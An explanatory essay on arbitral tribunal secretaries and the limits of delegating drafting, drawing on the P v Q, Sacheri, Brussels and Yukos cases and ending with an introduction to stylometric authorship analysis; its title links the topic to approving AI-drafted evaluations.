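# Ghostwriting by tribunal secretaries and what it teaches about signing off on AI-drafted evaluations

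## Arbitrators, secretaries and law clerks

In arbitration, the parties to a legal dispute agree, usually in a clause of their contract, to have it decided privately by one or more arbitrators instead of a court. The arbitrators, who together form the tribunal, read the parties' submissions, usually hold a hearing, and issue a binding written decision called the award. Many tribunals have a secretary, usually a junior lawyer, whose work can range from booking rooms to drafting pages that the arbitrators then sign. Losing parties have sometimes argued that the secretary did the judging. People who approve AI-drafted evaluations are in a similar position to those arbitrators, since they too answer for a text they did not write.

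### How arbitration works

Companies and states use arbitration mainly for disputes that cross borders, where neither side wants to appear in the other's courts. In a survey by Queen Mary University of London, 87% of respondents preferred it for such disputes, according to a digest by the law firm HSF Kramer, *2025 QMUL International Arbitration Survey* (2025). A tribunal often has three arbitrators. Each side nominates one, and the third presides. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris administers many of these cases. Under its *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), the tribunal decides by majority, and the presiding arbitrator decides alone if there is no majority. The award must give reasons and binds the parties, who also waive every right to contest it that the law allows them to waive.

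Parties to a lawsuit can sometimes choose the court but hardly ever the judge, whereas parties to an arbitration can choose the arbitrator. Jensen (2020), in *Secretaries to Arbitral Tribunals*, argues that this choice is *intuitu personae*, or made for the particular individual, and that it limits how much help an arbitrator may take. The same reasoning appears in BLP's *Research based report on the use of tribunal secretaries* (2015), a law firm's survey of practitioners: people who have given up their right to go to court can reasonably expect the arbitrator they chose to weigh the evidence and do the legal analysis. However, respondents to Queen Mary University of London's *2015 International Arbitration Survey* (2015) ranked the choice of arbitrator fourth among arbitration's valuable features, after the enforceability of awards, the avoidance of particular legal systems, and flexibility.

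Being chosen gives an arbitrator a personal mandate, which is the duty to decide the case personally. In *P v Q & Ors*, the English judge Popplewell (2017) quoted Gary Born, who wrote a leading treatise on arbitration, on what an arbitrator cannot delegate: deciding the case, attending hearings and deliberations (the arbitrators' private discussions), and evaluating the parties' submissions and evidence. Popplewell's own test was that each arbitrator must bring personal and independent judgment to the decision, take account of both sides' submissions, and use reasonable diligence. He thought the amount of work this requires depends on the decision.

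A party who thinks that someone other than the arbitrators decided the case has two main remedies in court. One is setting aside, which cancels an award already issued. A court, normally in the country where the arbitration has its legal seat, can set aside an award only on limited grounds and does not rehear the dispute. Dutch law includes breach of the tribunal's mandate among those grounds, and Živković's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* describes how Russia relied on it against the Yukos awards.

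A party can seek an arbitrator's removal while the case is still running. The complaint usually goes first to the institution that administers the arbitration. At the ICC, a party has 30 days to complain after learning the relevant facts. In England the party can then apply to the High Court, which can remove an arbitrator under section 24 of the Arbitration Act 1996 for failing to conduct the proceedings properly, if the failure causes substantial injustice. Popplewell thought a court should be very slow to disagree with an institution that had already rejected the complaint.

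The court does not ask in either procedure whether the tribunal's decision was right, so even a sensible award can fail if the arbitrators left the decision to someone else. England allows a separate appeal on points of law, but the parties can exclude it. Most users seem content with this limited review, as the majority of respondents to Queen Mary's 2015 survey did not want an appeal on the merits. But a losing party who cannot challenge the outcome itself has a strong reason to look for faults in how the tribunal worked. Complaints about secretaries partly reflect that incentive, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how often secretaries decide cases.

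### What secretaries do

The fullest description of the job comes from a 2014 guide by Young ICCA, the junior branch of the International Council for Commercial Arbitration. Its authors had between them served as secretary in more than 90 arbitrations. They thought that a secretary could properly:

- communicate with the parties and organise hearings
- manage correspondence and evidence
- research questions of law and particular questions of fact
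- draft procedural orders, which are the tribunal's instructions on how the case will run
- write chronologies and summaries of the parties' submissions
- attend the deliberations
- draft "appropriate parts of the award"

All of this was subject to the tribunal's direction and supervision. The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) gave a shorter list in its 2015 notes for arbitrators: organising papers, highlighting legal authorities, keeping chronologies, reserving hearing rooms and sending letters.

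Few people object to a secretary booking rooms. The Australian Disputes Centre (2017) explains that the disagreement is about tasks closer to the substance, such as legal research, reviewing evidence, and drafting even the factual or routine parts of an award. Whoever summarizes the evidence has to choose what to leave out, though the summary may look neutral. BLP raised the possibility that a partial view could enter a research note or summary this way, before any arbitrator had formed an opinion.

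The tribunal normally picks the secretary, and in practice the presiding arbitrator often makes the choice. Lawyers who sit as arbitrators often choose a colleague, according to MoloLamken's *What is a tribunal secretary, and what do they do?*. Young ICCA called it common practice to recruit from the presiding arbitrator's own firm or organisation. According to Ciarb's *New solutions for the arbitration community*, tribunals that wanted an outsider relied on word of mouth until an online platform opened in March 2024. Article 44 of the ICC's 2026 rules requires the tribunal to consult the parties, and Pinsent Masons' *How the ICC’s 2026 rules formalise tribunal secretary role* treats this as giving each party a veto. The LCIA requires the parties' express agreement.

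Rules on paying secretaries also vary. At the ICC, a tribunal can reclaim a secretary's reasonable expenses, but the appointment may not otherwise cost the parties anything, so the secretary's pay typically comes out of the arbitrators' own fees. The ICC also bans side agreements with the parties about a secretary's fees. The president of its arbitration court, Salomon (2026), said in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* that the purpose was to make costs predictable. Pinsent Masons' lawyers think the purpose is also to stop arbitrators from using the secretary as a junior arbitrator and escaping the ICC's control over what arbitrators earn. Guidance in Hong Kong and Australia, as the Australian Disputes Centre described it in 2017, depended on how the arbitrators charged. The secretary's fees were added to the arbitrators' fees if they billed by the hour,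 but came out of the arbitrators' fees if those depended on the amount in dispute.

These arrangements create different incentives. An arbitrator on a fixed fee gains by delegating work whenever the time saved is worth more than the secretary costs. When everyone bills by the hour, the parties gain most directly, because secretaries charge less than arbitrators.

Saving money and time is also the usual argument for having a secretary at all. ICCA links the growing use of secretaries to more complex cases and larger sums in dispute. When BLP asked practitioners about the possible advantages, 77% agreed that the tribunal would spend less time on administration, 74% that the case would be better organised, and 53% that the arbitrators would have more time to focus on the decision. Only 23% saw less preparation time for the tribunal as an advantage. The respondents apparently wanted secretaries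 to free arbitrators to concentrate on the case, and were much less keen on secretaries doing that for them.

### The "fourth arbitrator"

One of the first known challenges involving a secretary reached the Paris Court of Appeal in 1990. Honeywell Bull sought to set aside an ICC award, complaining that the secretary had interfered during a two-day hearing. According to Reed Smith's *The ‘fourth arbitrator’* (2021), the court said that the tribunal was free to appoint a secretary, and that the company had not explained why any interference would have hurt it more than its opponent.

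The case prompted little debate. In *Aligning Arbitrator Assistance with the Parties' Legitimate Expectations*, Jensen (2020) writes that assistance to tribunals was still a "nontopic" around 2000. Secretaries sat in many hearing rooms, and lawyers quietly assumed that arbitrators had some back-office support.

In a 2002 article, "The Fourth Arbitrator?", the arbitration practitioner Constantine Partasides gave a name to the concern that tribunal secretaries play too large a role. Reed Smith's lawyers quote him as saying that the phrase referred to this concern "rather than to a state of affairs that is presently believed to ...". He thought the concern needed an answer even if it had no basis, because it could still damage the legitimacy of arbitration.

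Ten years later he wrote more bluntly that few practices in arbitration better deserved to be called "hypocrisy". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Miss Moneypenny vs the Fourth Musketeer* (2013) quotes the remark in discussing a 2012 note from the ICC. The ICC treated the secretary's job as mainly administrative and told arbitrators that they had a duty to draft any decision personally, though many arbitrators worked differently.

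### What practitioners accept

Queen Mary University of London (2013) found that tribunals used secretaries in 35% of arbitrations, with a higher rate among lawyers from civil law countries (46%) than among common lawyers (24%). Of the arbitrators, 70% said that their secretaries drafted procedural orders and the non-substantive parts of awards, despite the ICC's note. Only 10% said that secretaries drafted substantive parts, and 4% that secretaries discussed the merits with them. The researchers concluded that the usual concerns were "generally unjustified", but the answers are too weak to support that conclusion. The arbitrators were reporting on their own conduct, and many of their colleagues and clients disapprove of the practice, so the 10% is better read as a minimum.

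Young ICCA surveyed practitioners, users and institutions in 2012 about what secretaries should do, and 95% supported the use of secretaries. Support fell as the tasks came closer to the decision, and the roughly 100 practitioners in a second survey, in 2013, showed little enthusiasm for secretaries joining the deliberations. Popplewell set out the figures in his judgment. BLP asked similar questions in 2015 and received 58 responses.

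| Task | In favour, Young ICCA (2012, except where marked) | In favour, BLP (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 68.8% | 47% |
| Drafting procedural orders | 60.2% | 51% |
| Drafting parts of the award | 45.2% | 40% for non-substantive parts, 10% for the merits |
| Analysing the parties' submissions | 38.7% | 14% for a written legal analysis to go into the award |
| Taking part in deliberations | 16.5% (2013) | 10% |

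The lower figures in 2015 do not show that opinion had hardened, because BLP's sample was small and drawn heavily from the firm's own network, and several of its questions were narrower. The narrower questions are useful because Young ICCA's 45.2% for "parts of the award" could cover anything from the procedural history to the reasons for the result, and BLP's respondents treated these very differently. While 74% would let a secretary write a note of the procedural history, only 10% would allow this for the merits. Similarly, 58% would let the secretary sit in on deliberations, but only 10% would let the secretary join in.

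Queen Mary's much larger 2015 survey, with 763 responses, had similar results. Of those who answered, 82% had used secretaries or seen others use them, 68% thought the practice needed regulation, and a vast majority considered it inappropriate for secretaries to do merits-related work.

### The comparison with law clerks

Judges get similar help from law clerks, who do research, give advice and often draft opinions. Defenders of secretaries like this comparison, and Popplewell made it too. He argued that a judge can hear a clerk's views and still reach an independent judgment, so an arbitrator can presumably do the same with a secretary's. He added that the danger of undue influence may be greater for arbitrators with no judicial background, because judges are used to deciding for themselves with junior assistants around them. He cited no research for this, and experienced judges may rely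 on their clerks more than they realise.

Even equally skilled law clerks and tribunal secretaries work under different conditions. A law clerk holds a public post on a public salary, and lawyers generally know that clerks exist and roughly what they do. A tribunal secretary serves in a private case, may come from the presiding arbitrator's firm, and does work that the parties mostly cannot see. Litigants did not choose their judge, so a clerk's involvement does not undermine a choice they made. They can also usually appeal if a clerk's draft leads the judge into a legal error, whereas the parties to an arbitration usually have to accept the error. An arrangement that seems harmless in court can therefore be a fair cause for complaint in arbitration.

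### Authorship, decision and disclosure

Much of the argument about secretaries conflates three questions: who wrote the text, who made the decision, and who knew about the help. *The Problem of Padawan*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, distinguishes the first two and accepts a secretary drafting the award as long as the draft fully reflects the tribunal's will. Someone could agree with that and still object to the practice, because an outsider reading the award can't easily check whose will it reflects.

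Suppose a sole arbitrator hears a dispute about a faulty turbine. She reads the file, listens to the witnesses, concludes that the seller is liable, and tells her secretary why. The secretary writes the entire forty-page award, and the arbitrator checks it against her notes, corrects two paragraphs and signs it. The parties believe that the secretary only handled the paperwork. The arbitrator made the decision, but the secretary wrote the award, and the parties were misled about the secretary's role. If the arbitrator had instead skipped the file, adopted the conclusion in the secretary's memo and written the award herself, she would be the author of a decision that the secretary had made.

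## When drafting becomes deciding

Most complaints that a secretary did the judging rest on the same argument:

1. The parties chose this arbitrator to decide their dispute.
2. The arbitrator cannot pass that duty to anyone else.
3. Weighing the submissions and writing the reasons are part of deciding.
4. The secretary weighed the submissions and wrote the reasons.
5. The arbitrator therefore breached the duty to decide in person.

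Courts accept that parties choose their arbitrator, who cannot delegate the decision. In a 2015 case, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court affirmed that parties appoint arbitrators *intuitu personae* (for their personal qualities), but it still rejected the challenge (Global Arbitration News, *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Decision Deals with the Permissible Use*, 2015). Sometimes nobody disputes what the secretary did.

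The disagreement is mostly about what it means to say that weighing and writing are part of deciding. An arbitrator who hasn't weighed the submissions hasn't decided the case, but this doesn't help the challengers, because the arbitrator can still weigh the evidence even if a secretary does too. The challengers need a stronger claim, that only the arbitrator may do this work and that a secretary who does any of it has taken over part of the decision. Judges in England, Switzerland and Belgium have rejected that claim.

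The challengers have a stronger case about drafting than about weighing evidence. Two people can weigh the same evidence, but normally only one of them writes the first draft. In his 2002 article, Partasides argued that even a careful review leaves the secretary some power over what to emphasise and what to omit, and that the arbitrator may not be able to spot those choices. "The act of writing is the ultimate safeguard of intellectual control," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Dedezade's *Be nice to the kid in the corner*. By 2012 he thought that some people needed to write the first draft to keep that control and others didn't, and that arbitrators had to judge for themselves which kind they were. If his later view is right, a court can't infer from the secretary's authorship alone that the arbitrator lost control of the decision.

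### P v Q

*P v Q*, which Popplewell decided in the English High Court in February 2017, shows in detail how one tribunal worked with its secretary. After P and Q (not their real names) entered into a joint venture, Q brought an LCIA arbitration against P for fraudulent misrepresentation and breach of warranty. The chairman appointed a secretary in about August 2014, with the parties' agreement. The secretary was a qualified lawyer who had worked at a large US firm and then as the chairman's legal adviser. The parties set no limits on his tasks.

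P later objected to the way the tribunal had made three procedural decisions:

- **Record sharing (2015).** The question was whether documents could pass between this arbitration and another one about the same rights. The parties had come to agree on most of it, and the tribunal postponed the rest, which concerned confidential witness evidence. The decision was six pages long.
- **Stay (July 2015).** P wanted the tribunal to pause the case until the other arbitration had been heard. The tribunal had already refused a stay in December 2014, and it now found that nothing important had changed. Its analysis took about three pages.
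- **Document production (February 2016).** Q alleged that P had not made genuine efforts to obey an earlier order to produce documents. The tribunal thought it too early to rule on that, but required P's lawyers to certify what steps they had taken. P then disclosed about 10,000 more documents. The decision ran to about 65 pages, most of them summaries of the issues and of each side's arguments.

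On 22 March 2016, P's lawyers asked the tribunal for more time to comply with the document decision. The next day the chairman tried to forward their email to the secretary with the question "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?", but sent it to a paralegal at P's law firm instead.

P's lawyers demanded a full account of the secretary's work and copies of the tribunal's internal communications. The chairman described the secretary's role but refused to hand over the documents. P then asked the LCIA to remove all three arbitrators. The LCIA appointed a panel of three experienced arbitrators, who rejected every complaint about the secretary. They did remove the chairman, but only because comments he had made at a conference raised doubts about his impartiality. P went to the High Court to have the two co-arbitrators removed as well.

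P had little evidence apart from the email and the time records. The judgment gives these hours, with R and S as the co-arbitrators:

| Decision | Chairman | Secretary | Co-arbitrator R | Co-arbitrator S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record sharing | 8.6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Stay | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4.75 |
| Document production | 45 | 33 | 10 | 13.5 |
| Total | 63.6 | 56 | 15 | 19.75 |

The secretary spent more time on the three decisions than the two co-arbitrators combined. P argued that only delegation could explain such a gap, and that the co-arbitrators had adopted finished decisions instead of deciding for themselves. Russia had used billed hours to make a similar argument against the Yukos awards, as Živković describes.

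Popplewell thought P was wrong to compare the co-arbitrators' hours with the secretary's, because the secretary's hours matter little if an arbitrator spent enough time to decide properly. So the judge asked, for each decision, whether the co-arbitrators' own hours were enough, and concluded that they were, given how short or repetitive the reasoning was. The secretary's hours also had an innocent explanation, because the decisions set out the procedural background and summarized each side's submissions at length, and preparing that material was a proper job for him. The judge also pointed out that the LCIA's rules allowed the co-arbitrators to let the chairman make procedural rulings alone.

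The co-arbitrators had told the LCIA in letters that they read the papers and formed a preliminary view before the chairman sent his drafts. They then checked whether each draft matched their view, and often found little to change. For the document decision, they said they had read the transcript of a telephone hearing and commented on successive drafts, and they considered one hour a reasonable time to review the final one. They denied "rubber stamping" and argued that agreeing with the chairman did not make them less independent.

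The hours show that R and S had time to read and think about the submissions. That fits this account but can't confirm it, because a person could spend ten hours on a draft and never seriously consider the opposite conclusion. Their claim that they had a view before the drafts arrived matters more, and the judge had only their word for it.

The email did not help P much. The chairman said that he had only wanted an update on outstanding issues. The word "reaction" doesn't fit that explanation well, but the judge saw no reason to doubt him. The judge added that the result would have been the same even if the chairman had wanted the secretary's opinion on the merits, because asking for an opinion does not amount to giving up the decision.

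P would have lost even if the co-arbitrators had behaved improperly, because it could not show substantial injustice. It had to show that the tribunal might have decided differently without the fault, and it did not try. It relied instead on its own loss of trust in the co-arbitrators, which Popplewell, the judge, did not accept as an injustice in itself. After the chairman's removal, the new tribunal had also reviewed the three decisions without the secretary and let them stand. Popplewell thought this defeated P's case. The review is weaker as evidence of independent judgment, because two of the three reviewers had approved the decisions the first time.

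### Process and function

In paragraphs 65 to 70 of the judgment, Popplewell explained how a secretary's help can be compatible with his test of personal and independent judgment. He distinguished the function of deciding, which is making up one's own mind, from the process of reaching a decision. Other people can take part in that process, which can include reading, research, discussion and several rounds of drafting.

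The judge used this distinction to answer the strongest authority on P's side, Born's list of duties that an arbitrator cannot delegate. The list includes evaluating the submissions and evidence, which appears to support P's challenge. The judge took Born to mean that an arbitrator cannot delegate the function of evaluating, though a secretary can still evaluate the same material as part of the process. This reading is plausible because Born also says that secretaries may draft portions of awards if the arbitrators carefully review the work.

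Suppose a secretary writes a memo arguing that the buyer has the better reading of a contract. One arbitrator tests the memo against both sides' submissions and comes to agree with it. Another assumes the secretary is right and moves on. The memo is the same in both cases and the award may be too, but only the first arbitrator has done an arbitrator's job. The distinction is sound, but a court can't apply it by looking at the secretary's work, because it depends on what the arbitrator did with that work.

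Popplewell wrote that a secretary who gives a view on the merits may create a real risk of inappropriate influence, and that no tribunal is immune. He thought the best practice is to give the secretary no task that involves expressing a view on what the tribunal has to decide. A chairman who asks for the secretary's reaction to a party's argument departs from that practice.

He nevertheless held that such a request is not misconduct in itself. The LCIA's notes and the Young ICCA guide were only guidance, practitioners disagreed about them, and the parties in this case had accepted the secretary without restrictions. Best practice is also a precaution, so an arbitrator who departs from it by asking for a secretary's opinion may still decide independently. Parliament reserved removal for much worse conduct. The judge quoted the committee that reported on the 1996 Arbitration Bill, which had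 in mind behaviour "beyond anything that could reasonably be defended".

The trouble with this position is that undue influence, unlike a crash, is usually invisible. If the law punishes only harm that can't be detected, arbitrators have little legal reason to take the precaution. A 2006 report by committees of the New York City Bar Association, which the judgment also quotes, offered a different answer to the same worry, which was to tell the parties what the secretary will do and get their informed consent.

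The three decisions in *P v Q* were procedural, and the judge approved the chairman's methods only for decisions of that kind. The test applies more widely, but a few hours spent checking the chairman's draft might be enough for a request to pause the case and far too little for an award of damages.

### Relying on a chairman who relied on a secretary

During the court case P added another argument, which the judge called indirect delegation. The co-arbitrators had left the first drafts to the chairman. P argued that if the chairman had improperly left them to the secretary, the co-arbitrators had in effect delegated their own role to the secretary, even if they didn't know.

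Popplewell gave three reasons for rejecting this. First, the co-arbitrators had never delegated any part of the decision to the chairman, so he had nothing of theirs to pass on. They had asked him for a draft and kept the decision whether to agree with it. Second, the statute allows a court to remove an arbitrator for that arbitrator's own failure, and an arbitrator who does the job properly has not failed just because a colleague does it badly. Third, the judge found no evidence that the chairman had delegated improperly. The chairman said that he edited and adopted everything the secretary drafted before circulating it, and his 63.6 hours supported that account.

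P tried to repair the argument by saying that the co-arbitrators should have checked how the chairman was using the secretary. The judge held that they had no such duty. Members of an experienced tribunal may assume that the chairman is giving the secretary proper tasks unless something alerts them to a problem.

This settles who was at fault, but P had also touched on a practical problem. The co-arbitrators said in their letters that they treated the drafts as the chairman's personal views and appreciated his wisdom and experience. People usually read a draft less sceptically when they trust its author. If a chairman has passed on a secretary's conclusions without much thought, his colleagues will give a junior lawyer's opinion the respect they meant for him. Each of them may have acted reasonably, but all three will sign an award whose reasoning none of them examined as closely as the other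 two assumed.

### The architect and the builders

In a Swiss case and an Italian case, arbitrators who were not lawyers got help from lawyers. The challenge failed in Switzerland, but Italy's highest civil court sided with the challenger.

The Swiss dispute (case 4A_709/2014, decided in May 2015) was about a property renovation. The parties had agreed that a sole arbitrator would decide it *ex aequo et bono*, according to fairness instead of strict law. The arbitrator was an architect. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, two lawyers from a Geneva firm assisted, one as counsel and the other as secretary. The architect explained in the award that the lawyers were helping because of one party's "openly hostile attitude", that the tribunal was paying for their help, and that their job was only to take minutes and give advice.

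The losing parties argued that the architect had really decided the case together with another lawyer, contrary to the arbitration clause. The Federal Supreme Court disagreed. It also held that a secretary may give some help with drafting the award, as long as the tribunal supervises the work and the secretary follows its instructions. Popplewell cited this ruling in *P v Q*.

The Italian case, *Sacheri v Robotto*, came from a construction contract. Quimbee's *Sacheri (Italy) v. Robotto (Italy)* explains that the contract called for formal arbitration, in which Italian arbitrators had to decide according to law. The arbitrators understood the technical side of construction but had no legal training. They appointed a lawyer as an expert, and the lawyer wrote the award, which favoured Robotto. Sacheri asked the Genoa Court of Appeal to annul it, arguing that the lawyer had done much more than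 put the arbitrators' decision into words. The court upheld the award.

On 7 June 1989 the Court of Cassation agreed with Sacheri. The arbitrators had said they could decide only technical construction problems. The court, as Živković quotes it, concluded that they had therefore left the final decision to someone else and "could not critically examine" it once the lawyer had written it.

The two rulings can be reconciled. The parties had asked the architect what would be fair in a dispute about building work, which an architect can judge without a law degree. The Italian arbitrators had to answer questions of law that they could not assess, so they could not have noticed a serious legal mistake by their lawyer. A reviewer who can't recognise errors in a draft adds no independent judgment, however long they spend on it.

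Global Arbitration News' *Brussels Court of First Instance Rules That Tribunal Secretaries Can Assist* describes an ICC arbitration in Brussels between the European Commission and two contractors it had hired to build sewers, water networks and pumping stations in Cyprus. The dispute was about defects, and the award favoured the Commission. Secretaries usually keep quiet about what they draft, but the chairman openly acknowledged that the secretary had drafted decision-making parts of the award, along with lists of questions for the chairman to put to the technical experts.

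The Brussels Court of First Instance refused to set the award aside. It relied on an ICC note that forbids tribunals to delegate decision-making and states that asking a secretary for memoranda does not release arbitrators from their duty "personally to review the file and/or to draft any decision". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Delegation of Tasks to Arbitral Secretaries* (2021) reports that the court took this as implicit permission for a secretary to draft even an entire award, provided the tribunal reviews the draft and corrects it to fit its own views. That reading is generous, since the sentence was apparently written to restrain arbitrators. The words "and/or" give it some support because they can suggest that personally reviewing the file is enough.

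Belgium's Supreme Court upheld the decision on 24 April 2023. The challengers had relied on a rule that forbids Belgian judges to delegate their decisions. Wolters Kluwer's *Belgian Supreme Court Rules on Delegation of Tasks to Arbitral Secretaries* explains that the court found this rule does not apply to arbitrators. The ruling is a limited endorsement, because the court did not have to say whether the secretary's drafting would have broken the rule. Wolters Kluwer's *Green Light for Secretaries to Assist in Drafting Arbitral Awards* finds the Belgian approach in line with the few decisions from other countries.

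### Four ways to produce the same award

In the dispute about the faulty turbine, the sole arbitrator's secretary could play a role anywhere from harmless to plainly unacceptable, and the parties might receive the same forty pages in every case.

Suppose the secretary writes only the procedural history, with the dates of the claim, the filings and the hearing. Popplewell considered this a proper task, and hardly anyone disagrees. The secretary could in theory slant the history, for example by leaving out the seller's two requests to inspect the turbine. But an arbitrator who knows the file can notice the omission, and the history does not decide who is liable.

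Now suppose she decides that the seller is liable because the bearings failed below their rated load, tells the secretary so, and asks him to write the reasons. This fits the Swiss court's condition that the secretary work under supervision and on instructions. But her instructions will not cover everything. While writing, the secretary may find that the seller's expert had a good answer about the bearings, a problem she would have found herself if she had written the reasons. If he tells her, she can reconsider. If he adds a new argument to get around the problem without telling her, the award contains reasoning that was never hers, and she has to catch it on review.

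In another version, the secretary gives the arbitrator a complete draft of the reasons, finding the seller liable, before she has told him anything about her views. She reads it and agrees. The Brussels court would accept this if she had personally reviewed the file and then approved or corrected the draft. Popplewell would call it bad practice, because the secretary has expressed a view on the merits, but he would not presume that she had failed to decide.

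Whether she did decide depends on what else she read, and when. If she had already studied the file and reached a tentative conclusion, as the co-arbitrators in *P v Q* said they had, she can compare the draft with her own view. If she turns to the file only after reading the draft, she can still reject the secretary's conclusion, but reading it first may bias her towards it, an effect known as anchoring. If she never opens the file, she has considered only the secretary's account of the submissions. That should fail the English test even if she reads every page of the draft and sincerely agrees with it.

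Finally, she might sign the award unread. This is delegation by any definition, even if the secretary's decision is excellent. In England the losing party would still have to show substantial injustice, although few things an arbitrator could do seem harder to defend.

An arbitrator knows whether she agreed with a draft or never read it, but an outsider who has only the award can't tell. Time records might reveal that she billed ten minutes for a forty-page award, but they can't distinguish careful reading from skimming. Heavy corrections would suggest that she engaged with the text, while a lack of corrections could mean either full agreement or no attention at all. The best evidence would be a note of her conclusions from before the draft arrived. But tribunals keep their deliberations confidential, and in *P v Q* the High Court refused P's request for the internal communications.

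Even an arbitrator who read the draft may not know whether she decided the case. Someone who read only the draft, or who read the file with the secretary's conclusion already in mind, can honestly remember weighing the case and agreeing. This helps to explain why Sacheri's argument worked. The arbitrators had admitted that they lacked the knowledge to judge the award, so the court did not need to find out how attentively they had read it. The Belgian chairman admitted only that the secretary had drafted decision-making parts, which left open whether the chairman had checked them.

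### Why courts believe arbitrators

In *Sonatrach v Statoil* (2014), Algeria's state oil company tried to set aside an ICC award that gave a subsidiary of its Norwegian counterpart more than US$500 million (Brick Court Chambers, *Half a billion dollar arbitral award upheld*, 2014). Sonatrach alleged, among other things, that the tribunal had improperly delegated work to its secretary, which the tribunal expressly denied. The judge, Julian Flaux, thought the denial should have ended the matter. Popplewell followed him in *P v Q*, where nobody had challenged the honesty of the co-arbitrators' letters.

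Part of the reason is that English courts want to interfere with arbitration as little as possible. Sonatrach had brought its case under section 68 of the Arbitration Act, which Ross (2014) describes in *Court shuts door on challenge to arbitral tribunal's findings* as a last resort for extreme cases. According to New Law Journal's *Arbitration* (2014), an applicant must show a serious irregularity that falls within a closed list of categories and has caused or will cause substantial injustice. If mere suspicion about the secretary were enough to override the tribunal's denial, losing parties could reopen almost any case in which the arbitrators had help.

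Popplewell had further reasons to believe the co-arbitrators. The LCIA panel, which the parties had in effect agreed to by choosing the LCIA's rules, had looked at the same hours and found them appropriate. P had also kept changing its allegations, and had accused the co-arbitrators of concealment before withdrawing the charge. Popplewell took these changes as a sign that P's case was weak.

He also relied on his own experience and the LCIA panel's. Experienced arbitrators and judges know how long it takes to check a draft ruling on documents, so their opinion is worth something. But they have also spent their careers approving drafts that colleagues or assistants wrote, and they may be too ready to believe that this does no harm. Both the panel and the judge defended the co-arbitrators' method partly by saying that tribunals normally work that way.

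These are good reasons to believe that arbitrators are telling the truth about what they did, but weaker reasons to believe that they can tell how far a draft shaped their conclusions. R and S could truthfully say how long they had spent and that they had agreed with the result. It was harder for them to know whether they would also have agreed with a draft that reached the opposite result.

The law mostly doesn't address that question, since the legal test is whether the arbitrators exercised judgment, not how much the secretary influenced it. A challenger therefore needs evidence of what happened inside the tribunal, and has to get it from the people it is accusing. Wolters Kluwer's *When Does a Tribunal Secretary Overstep the Mark?* (2017) concluded from *P v Q* that such evidence is hard to obtain, and that a breach and a resulting injustice are hard to prove. Failed challenges are therefore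 weak evidence that secretaries rarely decide cases.

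## Proving who wrote a decision

In *P v Q*, nearly all the evidence came from the arbitrators whom P was accusing. The Russian Federation had the same difficulty when it challenged the Yukos awards, and it hired linguists to work out from the text who had written it.

### The assistant in the Yukos arbitration

Yukos was one of Russia's largest oil companies until the Russian authorities demanded more than US$24 billion in taxes from it and auctioned its main production company. It went bankrupt in 2006. Three companies that had together held most of its shares brought claims against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector. The arbitration was seated in The Hague, and the arbitrators were Yves Fortier (presiding), Charles Poncet and Stephen Schwebel. In July 2014 they issued three almost identical final awards, one for each company. The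 sums listed in the High Court of England and Wales' *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026) total just over US$50 billion before interest and costs. Puertas and Álvarez, in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, call this the largest amount ever awarded in international arbitration.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an organisation in The Hague that administers such cases, provided two secretaries, and the tribunal also had an assistant, the lawyer Martin Valasek. According to Global Arbitration News' *A Discussion of the Yukos Case*, Fortier told Russia he intended to appoint an assistant even though the PCA was already providing administrative support, and Russia did not object. Russia later said that the tribunal had introduced Valasek only as an assistant and contact person, and had never said he would work on the substance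 of the case.

According to the Hague Court of Appeal's judgment, Valasek billed 2,625 hours for the second phase of the arbitration, which dealt mainly with liability and damages. That was 58% more than the arbitrators' average of 1,661 hours. The two PCA secretaries billed another 5,232 hours between them. Russia argued that since they had handled the administration, Valasek must have spent his time on the substance.

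This was a better argument than P's comparison of hours in *P v Q*, because it made the most innocent explanation unlikely. Someone else was already handling administrative tasks such as booking rooms, so Valasek would not have needed 2,625 hours for them. But substantive work includes research and summaries as well as decisions, and the hours could not show how he had divided his time.

Russia knew that Valasek had worked 381 hours to Fortier's 490 during the first phase, on jurisdiction. Global Arbitration News suggested that a court might hold it against Russia that it had not objected then. Russia could reply that the figure showed how much Valasek worked, but not what he did. But the PCA was handling the administration in that phase too, so by Russia's own reasoning the figure should already have made it suspicious.

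Russia asked for a rough breakdown of Valasek's work. The PCA refused because the tribunal's deliberations were confidential, and Russia turned to the linguists.

### How stylometry works

Stylometry attributes a text to an author by measuring habits of language. The most useful habits are often those writers barely notice, such as how frequently they use "which" or "upon". The use of these words depends less on the subject than the use of words like "tax" or "shareholder", and few people think to disguise it.

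The classic example is *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), in which the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the *Federalist* papers, a series of political essays from the 1780s. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words in his known essays, while Madison hardly ever used it. Mosteller and Wallace concluded from the frequency of this word and many others that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

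An analysis of this kind usually goes as follows:

1. The analyst collects texts that each possible author is known to have written, preferably of the same type and from about the same time as the disputed text.
2. The analyst chooses features to measure, such as common words, punctuation, sentence structure or short sequences of letters, and counts them in every text.
3. A statistical method compares the disputed text with each candidate's known writing and finds the closest match.
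4. The analyst tries the method on other texts whose authors are known, to see how often it gives the wrong name.

One of the simplest ways to do the comparison is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It first puts all words on the same scale, so that very common ones don't swamp the others:

z = (rate in this text − average rate across texts) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose "which" occurs six times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of two. The disputed text has it eight times per thousand words, so its z-score is 1. A candidate who uses it nine times has a z-score of 1.5, a gap of 0.5 from the disputed text. Another candidate, who uses it four times, has a z-score of −1, a gap of 2. Delta is the average of these gaps across a hundred or more words, and the candidate with the smallest average is the best match. Other methods use different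 features and more complicated statistics, but they also depend on comparing the disputed text with writing whose author is known.

A method like this always produces a best match, even when the real author isn't among the candidates. Awards contain a lot of material from other sources, especially the parties' submissions, so a passage may reflect the style of a lawyer whose writing was never tested. The known writings can also mislead if an arbitrator's earlier awards contain passages by earlier secretaries, because the analyst is then comparing the disputed text with a mixture of several people's habits.

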